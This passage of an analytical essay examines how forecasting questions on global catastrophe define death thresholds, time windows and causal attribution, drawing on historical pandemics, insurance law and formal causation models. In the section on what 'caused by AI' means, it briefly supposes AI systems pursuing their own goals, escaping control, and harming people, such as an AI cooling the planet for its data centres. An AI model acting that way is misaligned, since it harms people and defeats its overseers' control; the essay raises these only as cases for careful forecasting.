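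This problem is worst for slow disasters, especially when the deadline is close. If a disaster needs five years to kill 10% of humanity, it must begin at least five years before the deadline to count. With deadlines on 1 January, about 34% of the possible start dates are early enough for the 2030 version of the question, compared with 82% for 2050 and 94% for 2100. A forecaster who thinks such a disaster is equally likely to begin in any year should therefore give it less probability before 2030 than the length of that window alone would suggest.

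Alternatively, the writer could let the five-year period end after the deadline as long as the period begins before the deadline. The war of 2098 would then count, but so would some disasters that begin after the deadline. If a pandemic broke out in 2103 and killed 12% of humanity within months, the period from late 2099 to late 2104 would contain it, and a question "by 2100" would resolve yes. The writer could instead require the disaster to begin before the deadline. That is closer to what most readers would expect, but the resolver would have to decide when the disaster began, which may be hard for a famine or a war that escalates slowly.

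### The 25-year clock for near extinction

The Ragnarök questions on near extinction have this kind of overrun because they add a second time limit of 25 years for the 95% fall. A catastrophe that began on the last day of 2099 could take until the last day of 2124 to meet that condition. Metaculus' nuclear version is scheduled to resolve on 31 May 2101, so it has the same fault as the AI version. Only a catastrophe that began by 31 May 2076 would have the full 25 years before that date.

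Suppose a nuclear war in 2090 leads to a collapse that cuts the human population 80% by 2101 and 96% by 2112. Under the criteria, the question should resolve yes, but a resolver who followed the schedule would have to resolve it no or annul it. The 196 forecasters who put the chance of near extinction at 5%, given a nuclear catastrophe, may not all have assumed the same time window.

The long second time window also changes what the series' overall estimate means. In *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, an essay on the forecasts, Tamay multiplied the probabilities at each layer and got an 18% chance of a catastrophe this century and a 3.7% chance of one that wipes out all or nearly all of humanity. The 18% covers catastrophes by 2100, but the 3.7% should include population declines that begin before 2100 and reach 95% as late as 2124, so it is not quite the chance of near extinction "this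 century".

More than one catastrophe could occur before a deadline so far off. A nuclear war in the 2030s and a pandemic in the 2060s could both meet the 10% threshold. Tamay checked how much this matters for near extinction. Adding the probabilities for each cause, as though only one could happen, gives 3.67%, while treating the causes as independent gives 3.64%. The overlap is tiny because each probability is small. Ordinary catastrophes are more likely, so a question about "the" catastrophe should refer explicitly to the first.

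### How four past catastrophes would resolve

Past disasters are a useful check on a threshold and window, although the data are poor. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), part of the research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, describes the method behind all six datasets it covers as "educated guess-work". One widely used atlas gives totals only every 50 or 100 years, so it can't show how the population changed between 1347 and 1352. For older events, the check has to rely on estimated deaths as a share of the population at the time.

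| Event | Deaths, millions | World population, millions | Share killed | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 22–200 | about 450 | 5–45% | Disputed | Disputed | Probably yes |
| Mongol conquests, 1206–1405 | 41–100 | 400–500 | 9–25% | No | No | Only on the highest estimates |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 40–91 | 2,270–2,300 | 2–4% | No | No | No |
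| Americas after 1492 | 26–90 | 490–540 | 5–17% | No | No | Only on the highest estimates |

Of the four, only the Black Death has a good claim to meeting the five-year rule. In *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, Fabiano (2023) estimated the global death toll region by region. The deaths of a third of Europeans amounted to 5.5% of the world's people. The same death rate in the Middle East and North Africa would add 1.5%, and half that rate in China would add 3%, for a total of 10%. The China figure is close to guesswork because records from Asia are nearly absent. Fabiano also cites a review with a range of 5–15%. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) gives a much higher range of 75–200 million deaths, or 17–45% of humanity.

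Small changes to these assumptions move the result across the threshold. According to the University of Oxford's *The Black Death and European Expansion*, research since 2004 strongly suggests that Western Europe lost half of its people, not 30%, and the death rate was probably similar or slightly lower in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. If all these regions lost half, Fabiano's method gives a death toll of about 10.5% of humanity, without counting any deaths in China.

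The dates are disputed as well, and the evidence still doesn't settle whether the pandemic would meet a 10% threshold. If a total of 10% were spread evenly over Fabiano's seven years, a five-year window would contain at most about 7%, and the question would resolve no. Alfani and Murphy, in *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the Preindustrial World*, date the pandemic to 1347–1352, a period short enough for nearly all of the deaths to fit in one window. But they add that it may have begun in China around 1331. In that case a ten-year window could miss the Chinese deaths, while a 25-year window would include both outbreaks.

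In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives 41 million deaths from the Mongol conquests over two centuries, in a world of 445 million. That is 9.3%, so on this figure the conquests fall short of the threshold even with a 200-year window. Rough notes attached to the draft put the worst five years at 1.5–2%. At the high end, Jim Terry, in a comment on GiveWell's essay, gives 100 million deaths, or 20–25% of humanity. Even then, about 45% of the deaths would have to fall within a single window to reach the threshold, which is conceivable for 25 years but very hard to believe for five or ten.

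The Second World War falls short of a 10% loss under every time window, whichever estimate of its death toll is used. Steinhardt's tables list both 70 million and 91 million deaths, and the higher figure is 4% of the people alive in 1939. A 10% loss would have required about 227 million deaths. The war also doesn't count if the question requires a net decline, because the world's population grew. A discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction* puts the growth at 4.85% between 1939 and 1945. The U.S. Census Bureau's collection of historical estimates puts the population at 2.3 billion in 1940 and at least 2.4 billion in 1950.

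The loss in the Americas was far worse for the people it struck, but slower. Steinhardt estimates 26 million deaths over two centuries, or 5.2% of humanity. A table of *Comparative historical estimates of world population size (in millions) and life expectancy* shows the population of Central and South America falling from 45 million in 1500 to 15 million in 1750, while the world's population grew from 487 million to 791 million. Two of the worst epidemics in Mexico, in 1519–1520 and 1545–1548, killed 1.3% and 1.7% of humanity by Steinhardt's figures, but were too far apart for a 25-year window to contain both.

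Estimates of the population of the Americas before 1492 range from under 10 million to over 100 million. If it was 100 million and 90% died, the deaths amounted to about 17% of humanity. Even then, the question would resolve yes under the 25-year window only if more than half of the hemisphere's people died within that window.

A question about civilizational catastrophe would resolve no even though several civilizations were destroyed, which is an uncomfortable result. This is partly because a disaster on one continent can hardly reach the global threshold, and partly because of the time window. A writer who wants slow losses to count can add a second question about the decline from peak population, for example whether the world population will fall to 75% of its earlier peak before 2150. This would include the decline of 2% a year, but also a decline caused only by people choosing smaller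 families, so the question would need a condition about excess deaths.

GiveWell's essay sets no time limit. It defines its lesser grade of catastrophe as "a continuous chain of events" that involves hundreds of millions of deaths. This definition can include a long famine or a century of conquest, but the resolver has to decide whether the chain was continuous. Terry disputed the essay's claim that such events have almost no precedent. Terry counted the Mongol conquests, the Plague of Justinian, China's Wars of the Three Kingdoms and possibly the deaths in the Americas as precedents, using a threshold of 5% of humanity and no time window. According to Steinhardt's notes, the Three Kingdoms wars lasted about 60 years.

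The time window affects the historical base rate, the frequency of past events that many forecasters start from. Steinhardt lists two events that killed at least 10% of humanity in under a decade: the Black Death, which killed 27%, and the Plague of Justinian, which killed 15% between 541 and 549. Two events in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the published version of the analysis, gives 0.2% because it extrapolates from smaller disasters since 1500, using the pattern that events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent.

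With a five-year window, the Plague of Justinian might not qualify even on Steinhardt's figures, since about 9% of humanity would have died in the worst five years if the deaths came at an even pace. Fabiano's estimate of 0.6–4.4% for the whole series of outbreaks up to 750 would exclude it whatever the window. Without it, there is only one disputed event left, and the rate is 0.05% a year.

Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, these three rates imply a chance of catastrophe of about 14% (at 0.2% a year), 7% (at 0.1%) or 4% (at 0.05%). The forecast on Tamay's lead question stood at 35% in late 2025. A forecaster who defends that number has to believe that the annual risk for the rest of this century is about three times the highest of these historical rates and about twelve times the lowest.

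## Choosing a rule for the cause

A threshold and a time window let a resolver decide whether a catastrophe has happened. A question about a nuclear or AI catastrophe also needs a rule for deciding whether to attribute the deaths to the cause named in the question. The same disaster can resolve the question "yes" under one rule and "no" under another.

Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting over a border when an AI system that monitors satellite images mistakes a rocket test for an attack. A president believes the alarm and launches missiles, and the other side fires back. Smoke from burning cities dims the sun, harvests fail for three years, and 12% of humanity dies, mostly from pneumonia and other infections after months of hunger. One could reasonably call this a war, a nuclear catastrophe, an AI catastrophe or a famine.

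A question writer can attribute a catastrophe to its principal cause, the immediate mechanism of death, or the first event in the chain. The writer can also apply a but-for test or divide responsibility among several causes.

### Principal cause

The Ragnarök series attributes a catastrophe to its principal cause. The headline on Metaculus is about whether a global catastrophe will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". A companion question about the date of such a catastrophe uses the phrase "principally due to the deployment of AI system(s)".

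This rule gives each catastrophe one label, so the probabilities of the causes can add up to 100%. It works well when one cause matters far more than the others. If an asteroid strike destroys a continent's harvests and cholera then spreads through the refugee camps, few people will argue that cholera was the principal cause. The rule works badly for the satellite alarm, because a resolver has no way to weigh a software error against a thousand warheads.

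The two Metaculus wordings also describe different events. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus and the system does exactly what they want, the catastrophe may be principally due to the deployment of AI, but the AI has not failed in the ordinary sense. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) reports that the forecast for a "failure-mode" stood at 46% in May 2023. It has since fallen to 25%, with 468 forecasters. People may have become less worried about AI relative to other dangers, or newer forecasters may read the phrase more narrowly, but the forecasts alone can't show which.

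Insurance lawyers have argued for more than a century about which cause of a loss is the principal one, because a policy often covers one cause and excludes another. In 1915 a German submarine torpedoed the steamship *Ikaria* near Le Havre. The ship reached the harbour, but a gale forced the crew to move it to an exposed berth, where it grounded at each low tide and finally sank. The policy covered the perils of the sea but excluded the consequences of hostilities. In *Leyland Shipping v Norwich Union* (1918), the House of Lords held that the torpedo caused the loss, so the insurer did not have to pay. The judges looked for the cause that was "proximate in efficiency", meaning the most effective cause rather than the latest.

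By the same reasoning, the missiles caused the deaths in the three-year famine, even though hunger and infection were the immediate causes. The case is less helpful for deciding whether to name the missiles or the false alarm as the cause.

Courts have chosen opposite rules for cases where two causes are about equally effective. In the English case *Wayne Tank* (1974), a factory burned down because its plastic pipes were unsuitable and someone left the heating on overnight. The supplier's insurance policy excluded damage from the goods supplied, and the Court of Appeal held that this exclusion would defeat the claim even if the two causes were equal. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man filed down the trigger of his pistol and then drove over rough ground, where the gun went off and injured a passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded accidents involving cars, but the Supreme Court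 of California made the insurer pay because the altered trigger was a covered cause.

A question writer can adopt either solution, as long as the criteria include it from the start. For example, the writer could add, "If no cause clearly contributed more than the others, this question resolves no." Without such a sentence, the resolver may have to annul the question.

### Immediate mechanism and first event

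A question that classifies deaths by their immediate mechanism might count only "deaths from blast, burns or radiation". This is the easiest rule to check, and it suits a war whose victims die in the explosions. But in the satellite example most people die of pneumonia, so a question about nuclear catastrophe would resolve no.

The mechanism rule is even less suitable for AI, which would usually kill through something else. Hadshar's summary of the XPT's forecasts on AI lists the mechanisms that participants had in mind: nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and novel technologies. The rule would classify several of these as biological or nuclear catastrophes.

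The opposite rule is to choose "the event that began the chain leading to the deaths". This traces the famine back past the infections and the failed harvests, as most people would want. But chains of events have no natural beginning. The border war came before the false alarm, and perhaps an election or a drought came before the border war. Someone could use this rule to attribute the First World War to the wrong turn Franz Ferdinand's driver took in Sarajevo.

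Doctors face the same problem when they fill in a death certificate. On the World Health Organization's form, the doctor writes the immediate cause on the top line and works backwards. The lowest line holds the underlying cause, defined as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death". For deaths from accidents or violence, the underlying cause is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. Conditions that contributed to the death but weren't part of this sequence go in a separate part of the form. Statisticians then count each death once, under its underlying cause.

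If a man falls off a ladder, breaks his hip, catches pneumonia in hospital and dies, the underlying cause is the fall, and nobody has to work out why he was on the ladder. The rule produces consistent statistics because it stops at the first medically relevant event.

That stopping point is too late for most catastrophe questions. A soldier who died in an explosion would count as a war death, but a child who died of pneumonia after two years of hunger would probably count as a death from malnutrition or infection. A question that relied on certified causes could miss most of the deaths from a nuclear winter.

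### The XPT's but-for test

The XPT's nuclear question avoids this by counting indirect deaths. Its fine print includes deaths where nuclear weapons are "the direct or proximate cause", and gives the example of a nuclear exchange that kills fewer than 10% of people at first but leads to a nuclear winter that kills the rest.

The fine print defines "proximate cause" by a but-for test. An event counts if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, had nuclear weapons not played a "substantial" role in the year before it. Forecasters can check this by asking whether the event would have been dramatically less likely if the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If not, the weapons were not a proximate cause.

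In the satellite example, if the warheads had been duds, no cities would have burned and no famine would have followed, so the nuclear question resolves yes.

A lawyer could misread the rule's name, because courts usually treat but-for causation and proximate causation as separate requirements. In *Collins v. Thomas*, a 2007 Vermont case, the plaintiff had to show first that the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct, and then that the conduct was legally sufficient for liability. The second requirement excludes causes that are too remote, and it is partly a judgement about who ought to pay. Alexi's *What is the test for determining proximate cause of death* quotes a New York ruling that refers to "policy-laden considerations".

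Those considerations make sense in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the dominant legal use of causation as assigning responsibility to actors who cause harm. A forecasting question doesn't hold anyone responsible, and the XPT instead uses the word "substantial" and the one-year limit to exclude remote causes.

The one-year limit is ambiguous because "the event" could mean each death or the disaster as a whole. If it means each death, people who starve in the third year of a nuclear winter would not count, which would defeat the purpose of including nuclear winter. The organisers presumably meant the disaster as a whole. A clearer version would count deaths at any point in the five-year period if the process that caused them began within a year of the weapons' use.

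The check about failed weapons is a good addition because it removes only the explosions, not the weapons themselves. Suppose a country invades its neighbour to stop it from building a nuclear bomb, and the conventional war that follows kills a tenth of humanity. A but-for test alone might count this war, because it would not have happened without nuclear weapons. The check excludes it, as most readers would expect, because the war would have gone the same way if all the weapons had been duds.

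The rule is less clear about causes that make a disaster more likely without being essential to it. Suppose there would have been a 30% chance of famine even without the nuclear exchange. That is not "extremely unlikely", so the rule seems to exclude the famine. But if the weapons had failed, the probability would have fallen from near certainty to 30%, which many people would call a dramatic reduction. A resolver who relied on the check alone might therefore count the famine. A numerical threshold, such as "would have had less than a 10% chance of occurring", would remove the doubt.

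### The parallel questions

The XPT used the same test for AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) restates it for extinction, treating AI as the cause if the event would not have occurred, or would have been extremely unlikely, without AI's substantial involvement within the previous year.

The one-year limit works less well here. If a group uses AI to design a virus, stores it for eighteen months and then releases it without further help from AI, the AI's involvement is too old to count. The check also does not work for AI. In the satellite example, the AI has already failed unexpectedly, and that failure started the nuclear exchange. The resolver would have to imagine instead that the system had worked correctly or that nobody had installed it. A correctly working system would not have raised the false alarm, but without the system a tired human analyst might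 have made the same mistake.

The XPT classified pathogen disasters by the kind of pathogen. The main tournament's question, as quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would "be the cause of death" for more than 1% of humans within five years. A parallel question covered non-engineered pathogens. The versions with a 10% threshold were in the separate survey.

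These are the superforecasters' median forecasts for a loss of more than 10% by 2100, as Hadshar reports them:

| Cause | What it covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Incidents involving nuclear weapons, including nuclear winter | 4% |
| AI | Direct and proximate effects of AI | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | Genetically engineered organisms, whoever releases them | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | Organisms that nobody has engineered | 1% |
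| Non-anthropogenic | Natural causes other than pathogens | 0.05% |

The pathogen rule is fairly easy to apply, because a laboratory might be able to tell from a genome whether someone had engineered a virus. But the rule doesn't separate accidents from attacks. If terrorists released unmodified smallpox, the deaths would apparently still be attributed to a natural pathogen.

The non-anthropogenic question excludes natural pathogens so that a pandemic does not count twice. A reader who missed this exclusion would underestimate the risk that forecasters assign to natural causes, which rises from 0.05% to about 1.05% when natural pathogens are included.

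The other categories can overlap. The satellite example would count as both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe, and an AI-designed virus could count as both an AI and an engineered-pathogen catastrophe. With overlaps, the probability of at least one catastrophe should be lower than the sum of the separate probabilities. The five forecasts add up to about 8%, but the superforecasters' median for a catastrophe from any cause was 9.05%. They may still have accounted for the overlaps, because medians need not add up and some catastrophes, such as a conventional war, fit none of the five categories.

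### When removing one cause changes nothing

A but-for test fails when an outcome is overdetermined. Suppose a nuclear winter and a new crop disease strike in the same year, and each is enough to destroy the same harvests and cause a famine. If only one of them had struck, the famine would still have happened, so the test implies that neither caused it.

It also fails in cases of pre-emption, where one cause acts before another can. Suppose a virus kills everyone in a city that an enemy was going to destroy with a nuclear weapon a week later. The virus plainly killed them, but they would have died anyway.

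Courts have often turned to a looser test when there are several causes. Weigand (2019) describes how judges and litigants increasingly used "substantial factor" to improve on the but-for test or replace it. Under the substantial-factor test, a court can count both the nuclear winter and the crop disease as causes. But two resolvers can easily disagree if the criteria don't specify how large a factor must be to count as substantial.

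The NESS test is more precise. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea, and Richard Wright gave it its name, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. The nuclear winter and the crop disease both qualify, because each is necessary to a sufficient set that leaves out the other. The planned strike on the infected city does not qualify, because it never took place.

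The UK Supreme Court considered an overdetermined outcome in *FCA v Arch* (2021). Many businesses had insurance against losses from an infectious disease within a certain distance, often 25 miles. When the government closed them during the COVID-19 pandemic, insurers argued that it would have closed them even without the local cases. The court held that every case in the country was an equally effective cause of the closures. It compared them to twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when only thirteen or fourteen are needed. No one person's push is necessary, but the court thought it absurd to conclude that nobody caused the bus to fall.

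The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach similar results with equations that describe how each event depends on the others. For the infected city, let *V* = 1 if the virus spreads, *S* = 1 if the strike takes place and *D* = 1 if the people die. The enemy strikes only if the virus has not already killed them, so

*S* = 1 − *V* and *D* = max(*V*, *S*).

The actual values are *V* = 1, *S* = 0 and *D* = 1. A but-for test changes *V* to 0, which makes *S* equal 1, so the people still die. Halpern and Pearl allow us to hold other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. If we hold *S* at 0 and change *V* to 0, *D* becomes 0, so the virus was a cause.

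For the overdetermined famine, the answer depends on which version of Halpern and Pearl's theory is used. Under the 2005 version, the nuclear winter and the crop disease are each a cause. Under Halpern's later version, each is only part of a cause, which consists of the two together. The answer can also depend on which variables the resolver includes in the equations, so the theory makes disagreements explicit but may not settle them.

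Both theories count many things as causes. In the satellite example, the border dispute, the false alarm, the president's decision and the missiles could all qualify. That is fine for answering "Was AI a cause?", but it doesn't help us choose "the" cause.

Most question writers don't need the full apparatus and could instead add one clause to a but-for test: "A cause also counts if it would have been enough on its own to produce the deaths, and no other cause had already produced them." This clause covers the virus in the city and the two causes of the famine. It doesn't cover the people pushing the bus, since none of them could have moved it alone.

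### Shares of responsibility

If a catastrophe has many small causes, a question could resolve to a fraction instead of yes or no: "This question resolves to the share of the deaths for which AI was responsible." This works well if the deaths can be separated by cause, for example if autonomous weapons kill some people and artillery kills others.

Assigning each cause every death that would not have happened without it works badly when the deaths require more than one cause. Suppose a disease kills only people whom hunger has already weakened. Every death requires both the disease and the hunger, so each cause is assigned 100% of the deaths and the shares add up to 200%.

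Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a formula that applies to such cases. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. Each cause of the overdetermined famine gets 1/2, because the famine would depend on it only if the other were removed. If thirteen people are needed to push the bus and twenty take part, seven would have to drop out before any of the others mattered, so each person gets 1/8 and the group's total is 2.5. The formula measures how close each cause came to being decisive, so a writer who wants shares that add up to 100% needs another rule for dividing the total.

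One XPT question does resolve to fractions. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that forecasters predicted the number of laboratory escapes that would each kill at least 1,000 people by 2050. Because the origin of an outbreak may be unclear, a panel will estimate the probability that it came from a laboratory, and a 30% probability adds 0.3 to the count. The median biorisk expert predicted 0.5 such events and the median superforecaster 0.68.

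The 0.3 measures uncertainty about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, not a share of responsibility, and better evidence could move it to 0 or 1. By contrast, a panel could know every fact about the hungry patients and still have to decide how to divide the deaths.

### What "caused by AI" means

AI is the hardest cause to define because people use it for so many things. An investigator might identify a warhead from its fallout or a virus from its genome, but armies, laboratories and power companies may all be using AI when a disaster happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* calls its civilization-scale catastrophes "AI-mediated". A question that used this label without a causal test could cover almost any disaster in which AI carried information or orders.

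A but-for test does not solve the problem if it imagines away too much. In the follow-up project by Rosenberg and colleagues, AI counts as the cause of an existential catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel thinks the catastrophe would not have happened without the advances in AI made after 2022. The panel must imagine a world without any of those advances. By 2090 that world would have different companies, weapons and governments from the actual one, and probably different people, so hardly any of the actual world's wars would have happened in it.

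One forecaster in the project, whom the report calls Blake, noticed how broad this definition was. Blake thought it would cover both a lethal virus made with AI and a nuclear war that broke out because AI had shifted the balance of power. Given how widely people would be using AI, Blake thought, "it's hard to think of a situation short of an asteroid hit" that would kill 60% of humanity without AI playing a major part. Blake was one of the sceptics about AI risk but, partly because of this definition, gave a 1.5% chance that AI would kill that many people within a five-year period by 2100.

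It would be better to imagine removing the particular system. In the satellite example, the resolver would consider what would have happened if the false alarm had not occurred, not what the century would have been like without modern AI. The criteria should also separate three ways in which AI can cause a disaster:

- **Malfunction:** the system makes an error while doing a job that people gave it, as in the satellite example.
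- **Misuse:** people deliberately use a working system to cause harm, for example to design a virus.
- **The system's own goals:** the system pursues an aim that the people responsible for it did not intend, and harms people in the process.

An official would respond to these cases differently. Better testing might prevent the false alarm, but it would not stop terrorists from using a system that works perfectly.

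The distinction also changes how much people disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed both sides on AI-caused extinction by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 0.5% to extinction through human misuse, 12% to AI causing it intentionally and 3% to AI causing it unintentionally. The sceptics' medians were 0.03%, 0.02% and 0.01%. Roughly estimated by adding the medians, excluding misuse from the question would lower the concerned group's forecast by about 3% of its value and halve the sceptics'. The ratio between the two forecasts would grow from about 260 to 500.

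"Unintentional" is still a broad category. In the project's discussions, a moderator imagined an AI that lowered the planet's temperature to suit its data centres and killed everyone as a side effect. The AI would be pursuing its own goals without intending any deaths, so the catastrophe would presumably fall into the same category as one caused by a malfunction.

Other questions depend on what people intended. One in *Conditional Trees* covers AI systems causing more than a million deaths within a year, but only if the people with "at least nominal control" over the relevant decisions did not intend the deaths. This rule excludes deaths that an army intends to cause with autonomous weapons, but includes the satellite example if the president only wanted to stop an attack. It doesn't distinguish a malfunction from a system that pursues its own goals.

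A similar question counts "accidental" damage, defined as "unintended by the groups that designed or deployed the AI systems". If terrorists run their own copy of a model, they have deployed it and intend the damage, so the damage doesn't count. If they use the same model through a company's website, the company has deployed it and did not intend the damage, so the damage may count as accidental. A writer could fix this by including users' intentions in the definition.

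If respondents can choose only one cause, the causes listed must be mutually exclusive. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) had language models name the "primary cause" of an AI catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks or rogue AI. These categories mix people's motives, the conditions they work under and the behaviour of the system. If competition leads a company to skip its safety tests and its system then escapes human control, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AI are all defensible answers. Malicious use also includes the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, which might then behave like rogue AI.

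For that last case, the criteria could classify the catastrophe by whether the people who released the agents intended deaths on the scale that followed. If they did, the cause is misuse, even if the agents later ignored their instructions. If they only wanted to steal money and the agents went on to attack power stations for purposes of their own, the cause is the systems' own goals.

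## Assigning a collapse caused jointly by war, disease and AI

In the satellite example, one false alarm set off everything that followed. A collapse could also come from several dangers that strike at about the same time and make each other worse. The closest precedent is the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919, which began in the last year of the First World War. Historians still disagree about how many of its deaths to attribute to the war.

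### The 1918 influenza and the war

Phillips (2014) estimates in *Influenza Pandemic* that the First World War killed about 12–14 million people and the 1918 influenza about 50 million. Ó Gráda (2024) adds up newer estimates for each country in *H1N1 and WW1* and finds that the influenza killed 30–35 million.

Influenza spreads best in crowds, and the war created crowds on a huge scale. *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War* (Wever and van Bergen, 2014) compares two regiments at an army camp in Virginia. In the regiment with 45 square feet of floor per man, 26.7% of the men fell ill, compared with only 2.5% in the one with 78.5 square feet. On the New Zealand troopship *Tahiti*, 77 of 1,217 people aboard died. *Mortality Risk Factors for Pandemic Influenza on New Zealand Troop Ship, 1918* (Summers, Wilson and colleagues, 2010) found that crowding and poor ventilation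 had raised the risk of death.

Soldiers and sailors then carried the virus between continents. Phillips argues that the war in effect turned a local outbreak into a world pandemic, and that some civilians died for lack of care because the armies had taken so many doctors and nurses. Governments also put the war ahead of public health. Arthur Newsholme, Britain's most senior health official, drafted public advice in July 1918, but it was never issued. Two days after the Armistice, he said that isolating the sick and banning overcrowding might have saved lives, but that it had been necessary to "carry on".

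Other historians resist counting the victims as war dead. Ó Gráda quotes Jay Winter, who attributed the death toll to changes in the virus and not to the war. He also quotes Guy Beiner, who wanted to see a global map of wartime transport before blaming the war for millions of deaths in Asia. Ó Gráda considers this a minority view now, but some of the figures fit it. Neutral Spain lost 12.3 people per 1,000, more than twice Germany's rate of 5.4.

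The war probably saved some people too. Phillips describes how South Africa sent army doctors to towns and villages that had few doctors. People who caught the mild first wave were also less likely to die in the second. One South African district the first wave had reached lost 1.4% of its people, while a neighbouring district it had missed lost 7.8%. Troops who spread the virus in the spring of 1918 may therefore have protected some of the people they infected.

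A resolver assigning these deaths would get different answers from different rules. A rule based on the immediate mechanism would assign them to disease, since most victims died of pneumonia. Most people would probably also name the virus as the principal cause.

Under the first-event rule, the answer depends on where the virus first infected a human, which is still disputed. Gill and Oxford (2026), in *The 'Spanish' influenza pandemic*, argue for an early outbreak in British army hospitals in France. Doctors at Étaples examined 156 bodies in early 1917 and found an unusual bronchitis in 45.5% of them, and some patients had the bluish faces that became notorious in 1918. The case that the war started the chain is fair if the virus first infected people in an army camp, but much weaker if it did so on a farm in Kansas or in China.

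The but-for test requires estimating how many people the influenza would have killed without the war. Ó Gráda calls the question of how much influenza added to the war's civilian death toll "currently unanswerable", and speculates only that if the war raised influenza deaths by a tenth, it was responsible for another 3.5–4 million deaths.

Western Samoa shows how hard it can be to separate war from disease as a cause. New Zealand had seized the islands from Germany in 1914, and its administration let a steamer carrying influenza land in November 1918. About 22% of the population died. In American Samoa, where the US governor imposed a strict quarantine, nobody died. Without the war, Germany would still have governed Western Samoa, but nobody can know whether a German governor would have turned the steamer away.

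The resolver would also have to decide what to imagine when removing the war. The XPT's check for nuclear weapons is to imagine that the weapons fail. If every gun had failed in 1918, troopships would still have sailed and spread influenza, so a resolver using this check would attribute few of the influenza deaths to the war. A resolver who imagined that the armies never mobilised would attribute many more.

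None of this matters for a 10% threshold, because the war and the influenza together killed at most about 3.5% of the 1.8 billion people then alive. It would matter for a question about whether a war will kill 40 million people. Using Ó Gráda's estimates, the war's toll is 12–14 million without the influenza deaths, about 16–18 million with the speculative tenth of them, and 42–49 million with all of them, so the question resolves yes only if all of them are counted.

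### An invented case

Historians can't supply the missing numbers for 1918, so this section uses an invented case in which they can be specified. A war breaks out between two alliances in March. In June a new virus spreads from poultry to people, as it would have done in peacetime. The AI systems that allocate food, medicine and electricity across much of the world share a fault that makes them misdirect supplies when demand is unusual. Staff normally notice the problem and nobody dies, but this time many of them are ill or at the front.

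The world has 8.3 billion people, as it does now, so the threshold is 830 million attributed deaths. The table gives the death toll for each combination of factors.

| Factors present | Deaths, millions |
|---|---|
| War alone | 200 |
| Disease alone | 100 |
| AI fault alone | 0 |
| War and disease | 500 |
| War and AI fault | 300 |
| Disease and AI fault | 400 |
| All three | 1,000 |

Only the last row describes what happens. The others are estimates of what would have happened if one or two of the factors had been absent. For AI, "absent" means that the systems exist but work properly. If the three had struck in different decades, they would have killed 300 million people between them. The other 700 million die because the three coincide.

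The toll would have been 400 million without the war, 300 million without the disease, and 500 million if the AI systems had been repaired. All three figures are below 830 million, so any one of these changes would have prevented the catastrophe. Under the but-for test, the answer is therefore yes to all three questions about whether war, disease or AI was a cause.

That result depends on applying the test to the catastrophe as a whole. If the resolver instead counts the deaths that would not have happened without each factor, the totals are 600 million for war, 700 million for disease and 500 million for AI. None of these reaches 830 million, so all three questions resolve no. The XPT's wording leaves some room for both readings, because the headline counts deaths and the detailed criteria apply the test to "events".

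### Shapley shares

The deaths in the last paragraph add up to 1,800 million, although only 1,000 million people died. To divide the real total, a resolver could use a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. The resolver would suppose that the factors arrive one at a time and assign to each the deaths it adds to those already expected. They would repeat this for every possible order of arrival and average the results for each factor. Because the method averages over every order, the fact that the war came first does not affect the result.

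| Order of arrival | War adds | Disease adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, disease, AI | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| War, AI, disease | 200 | 700 | 100 |
| Disease, war, AI | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Disease, AI, war | 600 | 100 | 300 |
| AI, war, disease | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| AI, disease, war | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| **Average (millions)** | **383** | **383** | **233** |

The shares add up to the actual total, apart from rounding. Two factors that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares, and a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing. Shapley proved that no other method has these properties if, when two problems are combined, each factor's share must also equal the sum of its shares in the separate problems.

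War and disease tie at 383 million, so this measure doesn't identify a "principal cause". Comparing how many people each kills when acting alone would break the tie in favour of war, but comparing how many lives are saved by removing each would break it in favour of disease. The criteria would have to specify which comparison to use. The Ragnarök headlines don't, because they use only the phrase "due to".

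### When any two factors are enough

Suppose instead that any two of the factors together would kill 900 million people, with the other figures unchanged. All three together still kill 1,000 million, but removing any one would leave the death toll above the threshold. No factor passes the but-for test, so all three cause questions resolve no even though a catastrophe has happened.

To apply the immediate-mechanism rule, suppose that in both versions fighting kills 150 million people, the virus kills 400 million, and hunger and a lack of medicine kill 450 million. The results under each rule are:

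| Rule | All three factors needed | Any two factors enough |
|---|---|---|
| Principal cause, by Shapley share | No answer: war and disease tie | War, with 38% of the deaths |
| Immediate mechanism | No to all three | No to all three |
| First event, by date | War | War |
| But-for test on the catastrophe | Yes to all three | No to all three |
| But-for test on the number of deaths | No to all three (600, 700 and 500 million) | No to all three (100 million each) |
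| NESS test | Yes to all three | Yes to all three |
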